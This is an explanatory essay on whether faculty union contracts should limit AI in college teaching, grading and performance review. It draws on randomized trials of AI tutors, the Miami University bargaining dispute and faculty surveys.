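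The nurses reached their deal quickly. Talks began in September, and 99 percent of voters authorized a strike on October 15, eleven days before ratification. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a union of more than 4,000 nurses in New York had also won its first AI safeguards, in a tentative deal with the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system after a long strike. Pay and staffing were central to both deals, so neither proves that a union can win strong AI terms by threatening to strike over AI alone.

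A staffing ratio limits how many patients each nurse cares for. If a hospital bought software that helped nurses watch more patients at once, an enforceable ratio would still stop it from exceeding that limit. For teachers, the closest equivalent is a limit on class size. If the lecturers' contract capped each section at 30 students, the university couldn't create a course section of 120, with or without AI. With a cap of 40, it could merge four sections of 30 into three. To enforce the cap, the union wouldn't have to prove that AI had "replaced" anyone or that a job loss was its "direct result".

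A class-size limit wouldn't guarantee any one lecturer a job. The university could assign all four sections to one person and let AI do the grading, although it would have to pay that person for four sections and would save much less. To keep their jobs, the other three lecturers would also need a right to renewal. If Pitt's next faculty contract kept part-timers' automatic renewal and added a class-size limit, Pitt would struggle to use the lack-of-work exception while it still had four sections to staff.

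## How well does AI teach and evaluate, and has it replaced college teachers?

AI tutors can teach some college-level material about as well as people can, at least in sessions of about an hour. But none of the main trials put AI in charge of a whole college course. There is much less evidence on whether AI can grade fairly or review an employee's work. At least one for-profit college has replaced instructors with a chatbot, and many of its students were frustrated.

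The best evidence on teaching comes from randomized trials, in which researchers decide by chance which students or classes use AI. Researchers often report the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.3 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

### AI tutors on their own

One of the most favorable results for AI comes from a Harvard physics course. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a class in which students worked through problems together while an instructor gave feedback. Over two weeks, each of 194 students was assigned one lesson in class and another at home with the tutor. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI tutoring. Students typically spent 49 minutes with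 the tutor, compared with 60 in class. The researchers estimated AI's advantage at 0.63 standard deviations or more, because the test couldn't measure any further gains among students who got everything right.

The class was a strong comparison for the AI tutor. Harvard (2024) dates the trial to fall 2023 and quotes Miller calling the course "very, very well taught". But the tutor also had a lot of help from the researchers, who set the order of the problems and gave GPT-4 step-by-step solutions because they didn't trust it to solve the problems itself. A university that copied this method would still need a physicist to prepare each lesson.

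The trial covered only two lessons, with a test after each, so it doesn't show what students remembered by the final exam. The 2024 draft's abstract said students learned "more than twice as much" with AI, while the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), says "significantly more". Kestin told The Hechinger Report that he didn't consider the result an argument for replacing human interaction.

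A chatbot that gives away answers can leave students worse off. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey access to AI while they practiced math. Students who used a version that worked like ordinary ChatGPT earned practice grades 48 percent higher than those of students without AI, but grades 17 percent lower once the researchers took the chatbot away. Another version, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, raised practice grades by 127 percent and largely avoided the later harm. Both versions ran on GPT-4, so the difference came from their design.

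Ordinary chatbots don't always have this effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use any AI tool, and nearly all who used one chose ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. On a test taken without AI right afterward, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others.

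Part of that gain may have come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Excluding students who admitted breaking them, the gain was 0.15 SD. On a second test a week later, nobody broke the rules and the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 SD), though that estimate is less certain.

Students who had asked AI to explain things still seemed to be ahead after a week. The few who had AI do the work wrote much better essays at first, but that advantage disappeared when they had to write without AI. The students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the topic.

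*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found a similar overall gain of 0.23 SD among 334 university students preparing for an exam. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read the material before using the tutor, which is hard to reconcile with the Turkish result. The results may differ because the university students were rewarded for doing well on the exam, so they had less to gain from copying answers.

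*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared much newer models with human tutors. The researchers gave 2,383 people a practice test for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Each then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took another test. Those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos. Those with human tutors improved by only 0.6 points more than those with AI tutors, and given the margin of error, human tutors were unlikely to have a lead of much more than 2 points. The researchers found the two equivalent overall and on the math questions, but couldn't establish this for the verbal questions alone.

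The 13 AI tutors included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, a much cheaper model. Gemma produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors. Its computing cost was about 7 cents a session, while the researchers priced human tutoring at $75 an hour.

Still, an hour of test preparation is very different from a 15-week course in a new subject. The researchers measured only immediate gains, and no group practiced GRE questions without the tutor, so some of the benefit may have come from practice. Handshake AI ran and paid for the study.

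GPT-4 is several generations behind the best models of late 2026, so the Harvard and Turkish trials don't show the limits of current AI. A newer model should need fewer prepared solutions to teach physics accurately. But greater accuracy wouldn't fix the problem in Turkey, because students can still copy correct answers without thinking.

Stronger models may also not teach much better than weaker ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review that combines the results of many studies, found no detectable difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. In the GRE trial, students using Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more on average than those using GPT-5.5 Pro, and Gemini cost less. Reply speed may matter too, since students who got faster replies in math sent more messages and solved more practice problems.

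Students also have to use the tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading program with 355 elementary school students. Nearly half of those who were supposed to use it on their own never did, although their schools had set aside time for it. Students with an in-person helper used it more, but their reading scores didn't improve. College students are older and have grades at stake, so they may do better. But the GRE trial recruited people for a paid study and gave them a fixed hour, so it provides little evidence of how many students would still be using an AI tutor in the tenth week of a course.

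In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), Adak, Hazra and colleagues reviewed the wider research and concluded that AI tutors can improve learning under the right conditions. They found little evidence on whether students remember the material later or can apply it to new problems, the main abilities a degree is supposed to certify.

### AI in a teacher's own course

The strongest evidence over full terms comes from a trial that kept human instructors in charge. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) recruited 42 instructors, including some at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Their classes enrolled 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026, mostly in applied technical subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor designed AI tools for their own course, such as coaches that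 asked questions instead of giving answers or simulated people for students to interview. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to use the tools right away or wait a term.

The researchers measured learning with proctored, in-person exams and compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes. The classes that used AI improved by 0.26 standard deviations (SD) more than the others, or 0.32 SD when the researchers analyzed individual students. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 0.5 SD. The researchers also left out classes whose exams didn't reliably prevent AI use. They hadn't planned this rule, but it was sensible because AI help during an exam would have made learning look better than it was.

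The instructors had training, technical support and a platform for building their tools, but one still ran out of time to make the tool accurate enough for students. A department that gave its faculty a chatbot license and no time to prepare might not get the same gains. The trial involved many tools, and the researchers didn't report results for particular AI models.

Li and colleagues credit their result to the instructors' knowledge of their own students. They contrast this result with studies in which students did worse with generic chatbots or centrally designed tools, including a 2026 university trial by Liu and colleagues. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test a centrally designed tool in the same courses, so other differences between the studies could also account for the gap.

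Students may also need to learn how to use AI. In a university field experiment, Gallegos gave students guidance on using a course's AI assistant as a tutor. The guidance raised their final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and their chance of passing by 12 percentage points.

The evidence on using AI to prepare classes is less encouraging. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial with 193 middle and high school teachers in Turkey. Some got a ChatGPT-based assistant and used it for ten weeks, mostly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students found classes less interesting and less enjoyable. Exam scores didn't change on average, but they fell among students whose teachers had weaker results before the trial.

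Alp Sungu, who led that trial, suspects that stronger teachers revised what AI wrote while weaker ones used it unchanged. The researchers didn't observe any classes, so this is a guess. The teachers without the assistant could use other AI tools, which makes the comparison less clear.

Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* describes a trial in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's AI tutoring system, and reviewed its replies to students' math questions. That trial and another of AI in live math tutoring both found that AI can improve students' results. A cost-cutting university might try a similar arrangement, but the results would depend heavily on how many students one person could supervise while still checking the AI's replies carefully.

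None of these trials tested merging four 30-student sections into one class of 120 with an AI tutor. Li and colleagues added AI to courses that kept their instructors. Their results are a good reason to let professors build AI tutors, but they don't show that students would learn as much if the university then dismissed some of those professors.

### AI grading

None of these trials tested AI on grading work that counts toward a degree, and it is unclear how closely the best current models agree with professors on college essays. Professors disagree with one another, so AI doesn't have to match any one of them perfectly. A fair test would have two professors grade the same essays separately, then check whether AI agrees with each as often as they agree with each other.

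The percentage of matching grades can be misleading because most grades fall in a narrow range. If two graders each gave 20 percent A's, 60 percent B's and 20 percent C's at random, they would still agree on 44 percent of essays (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.44). With the same mix of grades, an AI grader that matched a professor on 72 percent of essays would be halfway from chance to perfect agreement ((0.72 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 0.5). This measure is called Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0.5 would be respectable if two professors also scored 0.5 with each other, but poor if they scored 0.8.

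Agreement on a single set of essays isn't enough either. AI can give the same essay a B one day and a B-plus the next, and its grades may shift when the supplier updates the model. A university would need to have the AI grade each essay several times and repeat the test after every update.

Contractor and Reyes provide some evidence on how AI handles similar judgments. They had a research assistant and an AI model each label students' conversations with ChatGPT. The two agreed 87 percent of the time on whether a student had AI do the work, and 82 percent of the time on whether the student had worked with it. Those rates are fairly high, but it is unclear how often two people would have agreed on the same conversations.

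Problems with a single right answer should be easier for AI to grade, especially if it has an answer key. Kestin and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI tutors sometimes marked correct answers wrong, which was one reason they gave GPT-4 full solutions. In the GRE trial, students could dispute the answers to practice problems that the AI tutors had written. They disputed the answers to about 11 percent of the math problems they answered with GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any tutor. Some of those students were probably wrong, but if even a fraction were right, someone would have to handle a lot of appeals in a class of 120.

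Bias could be harder to notice. The Hechinger Report, which published Barshay's article, has also reported that AI gives more praise and less criticism to Black students. Such feedback may look generous but give those students less guidance on how to improve. A professor who checked only each group's average grade could miss this bias because it is in the comments.

Universities may also use AI to judge whether students wrote their own work. In the undergraduate experiment, a leading AI detector flagged 6.6 percent of the text written by students who weren't allowed to use AI. Contractor and Reyes think some of these students used it anyway, while others wrote in a similar style or the detector was wrong. Proctors were in the room and still couldn't tell which explanation applied to which student. A professor reading an essay written at home would know even less, so a detector's flag is weak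 grounds for accusing a student of cheating.

### AI performance reviews

There is even less evidence on AI performance review. It is unclear how accurately AI can rate a professor's teaching from student comments, recorded lectures or syllabuses, or whether its mistakes would affect some groups more than others, such as faculty with foreign accents. The trials of AI tutoring give two reasons for caution.

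Student opinions can be a poor guide to learning. In the trial by Li and colleagues, exam scores rose in the classes that used AI, but students' course evaluation ratings didn't detectably change and, if anything, fell slightly. An accurate AI summary of those evaluations could still miss that students had learned more, and a better model wouldn't help because the weakness would be in the evaluations themselves.

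Teaching that scores well on measures of quality doesn't always produce more learning. Northcutt and colleagues had expert tutors compare the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems. They also checked transcripts for six signs of good teaching, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Some models that did badly on these measures still taught as well as human tutors. The transcript score also favored tutors who talked more. An AI system that rated professors from their syllabuses and recorded lectures could make the same mistakes, such as rating a talkative professor above one who gives students time to think.

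Summarizing student comments is probably the most likely use, because it saves a dean a lot of reading. If AI sorted 200 comments into praise and complaints and agreed with a human reader on 82 percent of them, the lower of the two rates in the labeling test, they would disagree on 36 comments. That might not matter to a professor who wanted a general idea of how a course had gone, but it could matter a great deal if a dean was counting complaints before a tenure decision.

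A better test would have AI and trained colleagues rate the same classes, then compare both sets of ratings with how students did in the next course in the sequence. Until someone does that, a university has better grounds for using AI to help professors improve than to rank them. Some instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues already used AI this way, reading their students' conversations with the tutor to see which topics were causing trouble.

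### Has AI replaced college teachers?

The clearest documented case of AI replacing college instructors is Maestro University, a for-profit school. In *The AI College* (2026), the think tank New America describes how the school substituted a chatbot for instructors, and reports policy failures, potential legal violations and widespread frustration among students. Frustration doesn't measure how much students learned, and some of the problems may have come from the school's management rather than from AI teaching. Still, the case shows that a college can try full replacement, and the results were discouraging.

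In 2024, when graduate workers at Boston University, including teaching assistants, went on strike, a dean suggested that faculty use AI tools to keep courses running, according to Inside Higher Ed. The suggestion was meant to get courses through the strike, not to replace the workers permanently, and AI models were much weaker then. A graduate union planning a strike in 2026 would have more reason to worry, because a strike puts less pressure on a university if AI can grade some of the work that strikers leave undone.

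Colleges can also cut jobs while adopting AI without one causing the other. Current Affairs' *AI is Destroying the University and Learning Itself*, an opinion essay, attacks Cal State for spending millions on OpenAI's chatbot while longtime lecturers faced layoffs. The money might have saved some of their jobs, but that doesn't mean the chatbot took over their courses. No one has blamed AI for the retrenchments at Commonwealth University. To show that AI replaced a teacher, a union would need evidence that students still take the course and that AI now does work the college used to pay someone to do.

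A professor who uses AI isn't being replaced either. Academe Blog's *Technology* page mentions a Northeastern University professor who secretly used AI to create course materials while forbidding students to use it. The students had good reason to complain, but the professor still taught the course.

Colleges are more likely to cut teaching jobs by enlarging classes, which AI can make work better. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot messages to students in college courses and found that they can improve engagement and grades. In a microeconomics course, women who got the messages earned final grades seven percentage points higher than women who didn't. The chatbot supplemented existing courses, but a dean who wanted to combine sections could cite results like these. The lecturers who weren't rehired would be hard to count as teachers replaced by AI.

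Unfilled posts are even harder to trace. Of the 25 instructors who used AI in the trial by Li and colleagues, about a quarter noticed changes in how students sought human help. One said that fewer students emailed about course logistics or came to office hours. If that continued, a department might hire four teaching assistants the next year instead of six. A union could detect this by comparing the number of assistants per student, and their paid hours, before and after the AI tool was introduced.

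AI can also eliminate grading work when students use it to do their homework. Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, stopped grading homework for accuracy because so many students were using AI to do it, according to *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026). Students now get credit for handing it in on time. Borcherds admits this is "not a very good system" but doesn't have a better one. If other departments did the same, graduate assistants could lose paid grading hours even under a contract that banned AI grading.

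*How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes changes to a machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon, near Pitt. The course usually has 100 to 170 students. AI agents could complete every assignment, so Kästner stopped using work done at home to test understanding. Students now have to show what they know in conversations with a teaching assistant, on exams and in a video demonstration. The course needs these conversations because AI can do the homework, and they take up assistants' time.

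## Should a contract limit AI in teaching and evaluation?

The case for limiting AI by contract is strongest where AI would judge employees and weakest where a limit would keep students from getting extra help. Better trials could settle some of the disagreement, such as how much students learn from an AI tutor, but not how much a university should spend to protect its employees' jobs or who should decide how it teaches.

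### The dispute at Miami University

At Miami University in Oxford, Ohio, both sides have published their positions. The union there has nearly 800 full-time faculty and librarians and belongs to the AFT and the AAUP. The Faculty Alliance of Miami's *AI Protections are Crucial for Student Learning* lists three demands: that the university not replace faculty or librarians with generative AI, that it not use generative AI to evaluate them, and that it notify the union of any planned use of AI that affects their teaching or research.

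According to Miami University's *Bargaining update March 11 and 12, 2026* (2026), the union's formal proposal of March 11 would also have restricted the use of AI with faculty members' intellectual property and made the freedom "to use or abstain from using AI" part of academic freedom.

Miami University rejected the union's AI proposal on March 23, along with proposals on shared governance and on paid time for union work. Its *Bargaining update March 23 and 24, 2026* (2026) gives reasons only for rejecting the paid time, including that the contract was less than a year old and nobody had shown a need for the changes. Miami may have had the same objection to the AI limits. The union later said the university had rejected its language twice.

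Miami also proposed a management rights article that would have let it decide "the deployment of instructional resources" and how to deliver academic services. Another proposed article would have made policies that the trustees adopt under Ohio law prevail over any conflicting contract term, so the trustees might have been able to override an AI clause even if the union had won one. The union rejected both articles on March 24.

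Its first contract, from 2025, had come with an agreement to discuss AI in a joint committee. An earlier draft, Miami University's *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed only that the committee discuss "a process for reviewing the impact" of AI. Since then the university has expanded its AI teaching. Thirteen departments were to add AI to their courses in fall 2026, and students could choose two new minors and a degree in the field, according to The Miami Student's *Miami’s ‘AI in the Majors’ initiative to begin integration* (2026).

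The contract expired on June 30. By September 21, only pay raises and health insurance were still in dispute, according to The Miami Student's *FAM frustrated as negotiations with university drag on* (2026). This suggests the two sides had stopped bargaining over AI, but it is unclear whether the university accepted some limits or the union dropped its demand for them. There is no sign of a final contract by early December.

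### Do students need a human teacher?

The AFT bases its principles on the conviction that learning "takes place between human beings". If students learn through a relationship with a teacher, and software can't offer one, a university that replaces teachers with AI gives its students a worse education. Whether the education is worse is an empirical question.

Three Miami professors, including the union's president, Theresa Kulbaga, wrote in The Miami Student's *College students should be taught by human professors, not AI* (2026) that AI invents facts, relies on biased sources and gives students a finished product when they need practice in thinking. They also called AI's educational benefits "untested", which was wrong by June 2026 because the Harvard physics trial and several others had found benefits.

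Their point about practice is stronger because the Turkish math trial supports it. But the harm in that trial came from a chatbot that gave away answers, not from the lack of a human teacher.

In many college courses, students also have little relationship with the professor to protect. A student in a lecture hall with 300 others may never speak to the professor and could get more individual attention from a chatbot. If the relationship is what matters, a union should care at least as much about class size as about AI.

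Defenders of human teaching can answer that a teacher's relationship with students develops over months. A teacher may notice that a student has stopped coming to class and persuade them not to drop out, and an hour-long trial can't measure that. James Davis, president of the CUNY faculty union, told NEA News that human connection is central partly because many CUNY students come from underserved communities. Researchers could test this by comparing dropout rates in human-taught and AI-taught sections for students from different backgrounds.

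Some people would want human teachers even if dropout rates and exam scores were the same with AI, because they think contact with scholars is part of what a university is for. This is a value judgment that no trial could refute. Students could still reasonably ask how much extra tuition the contact is worth.

### Who should judge an employee?

The argument against AI performance reviews depends on a value judgment, that people whose jobs are at stake deserve reasons they can challenge, and a factual claim, that AI can't give them such reasons. A chatbot can easily write a page of reasons for a low rating, but they may not be what produced the rating. If a dean writes the review, the union can question the dean about it in front of an arbitrator.

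Human reviewers have serious faults too. Colleagues hold grudges, deans skim files, and student ratings can fail to reflect what students learned. A professor in a hostile department might welcome a second opinion from AI. Employees also can't always challenge a human judgment. For example, APSCUF's members can't file a grievance over what their department's evaluation committee did.

These are good reasons to improve human reviews, but they don't justify AI ratings until someone shows that those ratings track what students learn. For now, a university that agrees to a ban gives up a tool of unproven value. If AI ratings proved accurate, a complete ban would be harder to defend, and requiring the university to disclose and explain them might be enough.

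The AFT wants only humans to decide on promotion, tenure and termination, but it would already allow a candidate's file to include an AI summary of student evaluations or an analysis of citations. This is a sensible compromise if the evaluators read enough of the original comments to catch mistakes. If they read only the summary, AI will have influenced their decision even though they formally made it.

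Miami's evaluation proposal described the criteria and manner of assessment as "matters of academic and professional judgment". The union could have used that phrase to argue for human reviewers, but the university could have replied that choosing an AI tool is also a professional judgment.

Students have a similar claim to an explanation of their grades, which can decide whether they keep a scholarship. The AFT therefore wants a qualified instructor to make the final assessment of each student. The Miami union's three demands don't mention grades, and its proposed freedom to use AI might have let professors have a chatbot do their grading. A union that demands human judgment for its members would be more persuasive if it accepted the same rule for students.

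### Who should decide how a university uses AI?

The AAUP has held since 1966 that faculty should have the main responsibility for curriculum and teaching methods. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, applies this principle to AI by recommending an elected committee that can challenge technology purchases.

The case for contract limits on AI rests partly on the value that people should have a say in changes to their own work, and partly on the prediction that universities will make better choices if they listen to the people who teach. *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026) gives two examples. Faculty at the University of Colorado Boulder obtained technology contracts through public-records requests, and a petition then led administrators to delay an OpenAI rollout. At Arizona State University, faculty complained that an AI application had reused their recorded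 teaching materials without consent and offered them to students for a fee. Advance notice would have let the Arizona State faculty object earlier. The Colorado delay shows that faculty can influence a decision, but it doesn't show that they improved it.

Universities can answer that someone has to decide for the whole institution. If 20 instructors teach sections of the same course, they can't each pick a different exam system. Administrators also have to balance the budget and consider students who haven't enrolled yet, while a union answers to its current members. This argument is mainly about who has legitimate authority, so evidence from trials won't settle it.

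University contracts already limit administrators' authority, for example with layoff rules and maximum workloads, so an AI clause would not be new in principle. A more serious objection is that faculty could advise on AI through a senate or committee instead. But at Miami, the university proposed that faculty policy recommendations be only advisory unless the contract or the university provided otherwise. Faculty who expect administrators to ignore their advice have good reason to want a clause they can enforce.

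A dispute over outdoor classes added to the mistrust. The union had invited faculty to teach outside on September 2 to celebrate Labor Day. An outside lawyer for the university called this an "unauthorized strike", and the provost's office told faculty to use their assigned rooms unless a department chair approved a change for a legitimate instructional reason. Kulbaga (2026) wrote in *Miami University Forbids Professors from Engaging in Planned Labor Day Event* that Miami had never before required a chair's approval to move a class outside. The order covered a single day, so it is weak evidence of how Miami would manage AI, but it probably didn't make faculty more willing to rely on the administration's goodwill.

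Notice is the easiest of the union's demands to defend because the university would still make the decision. The main difficulty is that suppliers keep adding AI features to ordinary software, and a duty to report each one could overwhelm the union with notices. A contract could avoid this by requiring notice only when a tool would change someone's duties, hours or evaluation.

### Will a contract fall behind the technology?

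AI changes much faster than union contracts. Miami's pay proposal covered three academic years. In July 2026, members of a New York university union approved a five-year contract with AI protections, according to UUP (2026). ChatGPT did not exist five years before that vote. A clause based on what GPT-4 could do in 2023 would already be out of date.

The two sides can revise a contract early if both agree, or they can include a reopener, a clause that lets either side restart talks on one subject. The Faculty Alliance of Miami proposed something similar in April 2024, a side agreement on AI that a joint committee would keep working on. The university would still need the union's consent to change a binding limit, and the union could demand something in return, even for a change that helped students. A limit that expired after two years would prevent this, but the union would then have to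 win it again.

Delay can also cause problems. The Community Colleges of Spokane wanted to wait until AI was changing more slowly, which the union's president, Jason Eggerman, thinks will never happen. St. Paul's school district suggested considering the issue in five years. By then an employer might have signed long contracts with AI suppliers and left teaching posts unfilled, and both would be harder to undo than a contract clause.

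Some rules will also stay justified longer than others. A ban on AI grading that rests on AI's current mistakes would lose its justification once AI stopped making them, while a rule that a named person must make and explain each tenure decision would still make sense if AI improved greatly.

### Cheaper help and protected jobs

At the GRE trial's rate of about 7 cents a session, 15 hours of AI tutoring would cost roughly a dollar per student. The same 15 hours with a human tutor at $75 an hour would cost $1,125, which few students could afford. A contract that kept students from getting the AI tutor would need a very good justification.

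Most limits on AI, including all three of the Miami union's demands, wouldn't stop a university from giving every student an AI tutor in addition to a professor. A ban on giving AI any work that union members do could stop it, especially where the union represents tutors.

The conflict is sharper when a university wants to use AI to cut teaching costs. Students would benefit only if they learned as much and the university spent the savings on them, and neither is certain. Kulbaga told The Miami Student that Miami already spends too much on sports arenas and outside lawyers, so she would probably doubt that the savings would go to students.

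A strict ban on replacing instructors with AI could leave students without a history course if their campus had a large deficit and couldn't pay a historian. The union might fear that a university would claim it couldn't afford an instructor whenever it wanted to save money, so a contract could allow an exception only when the university disclosed its finances and showed that it would otherwise have to cancel the course.

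Critics can also point out that unions have an interest in protecting jobs, whether or not that is best for students. That is a good reason to check their claims about learning, but it doesn't make them false, and administrators have an interest in cutting costs. The AAUP argues that faculty working conditions affect how well students learn. This is often plausible, since a professor with 40 students can give each more attention than one with 120. But if AI could teach introductory statistics better than people and at a lower cost, the interests of students and faculty would conflict.

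A union could still defend its members' jobs in that case. Losing a career at 55 is a serious harm, and a university might owe its employees retraining, severance or a slow transition even if students gained from the change. How much students or taxpayers should pay for this support is a matter of values, but it is harder to argue that they should pay indefinitely for worse teaching.

The union also represents only some of the people at risk. Miami's union covers full-time continuing faculty, so a promise not to replace them might not protect part-time instructors, who would probably lose their courses first.

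### What do faculty and students think?

In December 2024, the AAUP invited 5,000 randomly chosen members to take a survey and received about 500 replies in two weeks, from nearly 200 campuses. Of the respondents, 69 percent thought AI had at least somewhat worsened student success, 62 percent the teaching environment, and 76 percent their enthusiasm for the job. Seventy-one percent said administrators led decisions on AI.

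These figures show that many AAUP members were unhappy with AI, but they don't establish how common that view is among faculty. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. The 69 percent amounts to about 345 people, or 7 percent of everyone the AAUP invited. The AAUP cautions that the results don't necessarily represent its membership or academic workers generally. AI has also improved a great deal since 2024.

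At least 95 percent considered it important to protect job security, academic freedom and the ability to opt out of AI, among other things. Hardly anyone would call these unimportant, so a union preparing for negotiations would learn more by asking members whether they would accept a smaller raise in return for an AI clause.

There is less evidence about students' views. The three Miami professors wrote that students "largely agree" with them. Paris cites a Gallup poll as showing that Generation Z "loathes" AI and that its use of AI has stopped growing, but gives no percentages or sample size. Paris also mentions graduates booing speakers who promoted AI, though those graduates aren't a representative sample. Pitt's focus groups suggested that most students there use AI, whether or not they like it.

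Using a chatbot to study is different from wanting one to replace a professor. A better survey would ask students whether they would choose a small class with a professor or an AI-taught class with lower tuition, and whether they would accept an AI grade that no instructor had checked.

### Professors who want AI and professors who refuse it

Faculty are divided over AI in their own work. In the AAUP survey, a quarter used AI for tasks such as administration and teaching, mainly because they were overworked, and 15 percent said they were required to use it. A strict ban would anger the faculty who use AI to manage their workload, while a contract without a right to refuse would not protect many of those required to use it.

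Several unions try to satisfy both by leaving the choice to each person. The Miami union's proposal did this, and the AFT wants faculty to decide "if, when and how" to use AI in their own work. Paris, an executive council member of the Rutgers faculty union, writes that the union isn't concerned with whether someone uses Microsoft Copilot to clear an inbox. The union's April 2026 proposal deals instead with surveillance, transparency and faculty control over technology.

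One professor's choice to use AI can still affect another's job. If a professor uses AI to grade essays from 120 students, a dean may ask why a colleague who grades by hand can't teach more than 40. The colleague could still refuse to use AI but might have to spend every weekend grading for a larger class. A right to refuse AI therefore protects professors much more if the contract also limits class size.

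The AAUP's and AFT's principles can conflict in shared courses. The AAUP emphasizes the faculty's collective responsibility for teaching, while the AFT also gives each instructor a right to decide. If a department votes to use one AI grading system in all 20 sections of a course, an instructor who refuses can cite the AFT's principle, and the majority can cite the AAUP's. A contract would need to give one principle priority, or let the instructor opt out provided that students in every section face the same standards.

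Refusing AI completely may also be impractical. Nearly 81 percent of the AAUP's respondents had to use systems such as Canvas, an online course platform that can analyze student data even when its AI features are off. A professor who refused AI captions that a deaf student needed would put a personal preference above the student's access to the class. The AFT supports assistive AI when a university provides it as a disability accommodation.

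The AFT's principles would also limit professors who like AI. These professors could ask a chatbot to draft comments on an essay, but a qualified instructor would have to decide the final grade.
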